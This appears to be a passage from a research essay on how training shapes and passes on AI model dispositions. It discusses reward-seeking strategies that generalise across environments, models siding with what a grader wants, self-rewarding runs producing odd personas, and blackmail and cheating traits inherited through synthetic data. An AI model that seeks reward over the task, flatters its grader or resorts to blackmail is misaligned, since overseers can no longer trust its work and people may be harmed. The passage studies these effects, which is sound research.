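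*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model. A similar, simplified calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose each round of reinforcement makes a strategy 1.1 times as common relative to the alternatives, and there are 100 rounds. In a single environment, a habit suited to it and a general strategy of seeking reward both become about 13,800 times as common, so whichever was more common at first stays ahead. If the 100 rounds are split evenly across ten environments, each local habit is reinforced in only ten rounds and becomes 2.6 times as common, while the general strategy is reinforced in all 100. The general strategy can then overtake the local habits even if it started out 1,000 times rarer.

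Predictions of this kind may not carry over from one model to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so the failure to replicate could have many causes.

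Even repeated runs with the same model can diverge. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on the same questions in the same order, and let it choose its own reward for each answer. One run produced a model that claimed human-like feelings, another produced a Party loyalist, and another produced a model that announced its answers deserved full marks. This was a toy project, and the set-up probably exaggerated the effect of chance. If a model happens to reward an odd answer, it gives more such answers and may reward those too. Chance seems to matter most when nothing outside the model limits what can earn a reward. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, where an external answer key determined the reward, the three runs in each condition ended up close together.

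Developers who cannot forecast a trait may still detect it after training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and simple tools could identify the subject from the differences. General training on many subjects may leave less obvious traces, and when a trait such as blackmail comes from training on ordinary answers, there is no narrow subject to identify.

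### Persistence across generations of models

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026) argues that the behaviour companies choose for today's models will strongly influence much more capable ones. One reason it gives is *synthetic data*, meaning training text that models write. Companies use one model's successful reasoning to train the next, so the new model may inherit the old one's dispositions even if nobody decides that it should.

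Forethought argues that a new model can inherit dispositions along with ability, citing results such as the experiment in which honest solutions taught a model to cheat. This is a reply to the objection that a new model should inherit mainly ability, because companies select this reasoning for leading to right answers and not for the values in it. The blackmail and date-confusion results support the reply, since both traits were passed on through answers to general questions.

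Those experiments cover only one generation of inheritance, and what happens over several depends on how much of a trait each model passes on. Suppose a model shows a trait 10% of the time. If each new model shows it 70% as often as its teacher, the rate falls to 1.7% after five generations, much as epigenetic changes fade. If each new model shows it 20% more often than its teacher, the rate rises to 25%. In Google DeepMind's results, students generally showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. In practice, the next generation also trains on text from people and other models, and developers may notice a growing problem and correct it.

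Forethought expects that companies can change specific, noticeable behaviours fairly easily by training on counterexamples, but that broad attitudes and goals will be harder to change quickly. New models may learn from what people write online about earlier ones, although later training removes much of this influence.

People can preserve a behaviour as well. Changing a model's official guidelines takes agreement between many teams, users complain when a familiar model changes, and other companies build software that relies on the model to refuse certain requests. Public expectations can also protect good behaviour. If everyone knows that models are politically impartial, a company or government that tries to end that impartiality will attract attention. These influences resemble Baldwin's social heredity more than Lamarckian inheritance, because they work through people's choices and need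 no transfer between weights.

Forethought recommends that companies prepare for changes before they need them, for example by building training data and tests for alternative behaviours. The China experiment suggests that such datasets can be small. Adding 660 honest answers to 20,000 others prevented most of the false denials, but only because someone already knew which subject to ask about.
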